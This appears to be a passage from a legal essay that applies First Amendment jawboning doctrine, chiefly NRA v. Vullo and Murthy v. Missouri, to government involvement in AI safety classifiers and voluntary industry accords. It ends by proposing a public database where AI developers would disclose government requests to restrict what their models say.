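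In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Court considered allegations that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. They reasoned that an official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not coerce a private party into suppressing the group's speech on her behalf.

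A court asks whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct as a threat of government action intended to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's authority, the words and tone, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and any mention of adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat. The Supreme Court noted that pressure through intermediaries is effective because a middleman often cares less about the speech than the speaker does, and an AI company may care even less about one user's virology question.

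In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, Lakier (2026) reads the decision as an absolute ban on using threats or promised benefits to get around the First Amendment, however small the threat and whether or not it works. Some lower courts had required pressure strong enough to overwhelm the company's will. The Court did not expressly overrule those cases, and Lakier acknowledges that judges may continue to follow them. She wants some official pressure on companies to continue, since public criticism can make powerful firms respond to public concerns.

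Justice Jackson added in her separate opinion that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, because governments coerce companies whenever they enforce a valid law. A court must also find that the coercion abridged someone's speech.

### Applying the rule to the nuclear classifier

On the public record, the NNSA's project with Anthropic looks like lawful cooperation. The agency does not regulate chatbots. Anthropic describes a joint effort and mentions no penalty for declining. It advertised the project as a model for the industry and gave no hint that it felt threatened. But this account comes from a company that wanted the partnership to look good, and the underlying agreement is not public.

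The link to suppressed speech is also weak, because Anthropic's announcement does not say that a flag blocks an answer. In *Bantam Books* the Court distinguished an earlier case in which a state official in charge of weights and measures had issued a purely advisory bulletin of specifications. A list of indicators that a company may use or ignore is more like that bulletin than like letters backed by police visits. The same is true of CAISI's tests as long as developers remain free to disregard the findings.

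Different facts could change the answer. If the Energy Department threatened to end a developer's laboratory contracts unless the developer filtered out all public discussion of reactor accidents, the department would be using contracts to suppress lawful speech. An offer to drop an unrelated investigation in return for the same filter would come close to what Vullo allegedly did. By contrast, the department could probably insist on particular safeguards in a model it was buying for its own staff, because it would be choosing a product for itself.

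The White House Accord is a harder case than the classifier. President Trump did not ask for specific refusals, and the text contains no threat. But he leads a government that buys from the signatories and can investigate them, and seven months earlier he had ordered every federal agency to stop using one signatory's products. A company might reasonably hesitate to decline his invitation. If officials later cited the Accord's promise to monitor biosecurity when demanding that companies block particular lawful answers, a court would have to consider that background.

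A user might also argue that the classifier is effectively the government's own because an agency helped to design and check it. American courts seldom accept such claims. They generally hold the state responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the state's. The NNSA wrote the indicators, but Anthropic chose to build the classifier and decides how to use it.

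The European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to restrict expression to protect national security and public safety, but the restriction must be "prescribed by law" and necessary in a democratic society. The first condition normally means that people must be able to find the law and foresee roughly how it applies. A European agency that imposed a secret list of forbidden subjects would have trouble meeting that condition, even if every entry was sensible.

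### Restrictions that users cannot see

The publishers in *Bantam Books* could sue because they knew about the commission's lists and had lost sales. The Court let them sue partly because the distributor had little reason to fight over a few titles. A chatbot user is in a weaker position than either, because she can see a refusal but not who caused it, and she cannot see a monitoring flag or a gap in the training data.

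*Murthy v. Missouri*, another Supreme Court decision from 2024, makes this a practical obstacle. People claimed that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts. According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, the Court avoided ruling on that claim by tightening the requirements for bringing such a case. The plaintiffs had to connect the companies' treatment of them to particular officials and show that it was likely to happen again. A biologist whose question triggered a secret indicator would struggle to do either.

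Even a plaintiff with good evidence may win no damages. In 2025 a federal appeals court dismissed *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* after the Supreme Court sent it back. The appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law was not clear enough when she acted.

Persuasion proposes a remedy that does not depend on the courts, a public database where major AI developers would disclose government pressure to censor or manipulate what their models say. Companies might leave out the requests that frighten them most and could not publish classified details, but an entry could still name the agency, the date, the general subject and whether the company agreed. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed most of this about its nuclear classifier. If companies did the same for every such arrangement, users could tell a company's own restrictions from those a government requested,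 and anyone who wanted to sue would have a place to start.
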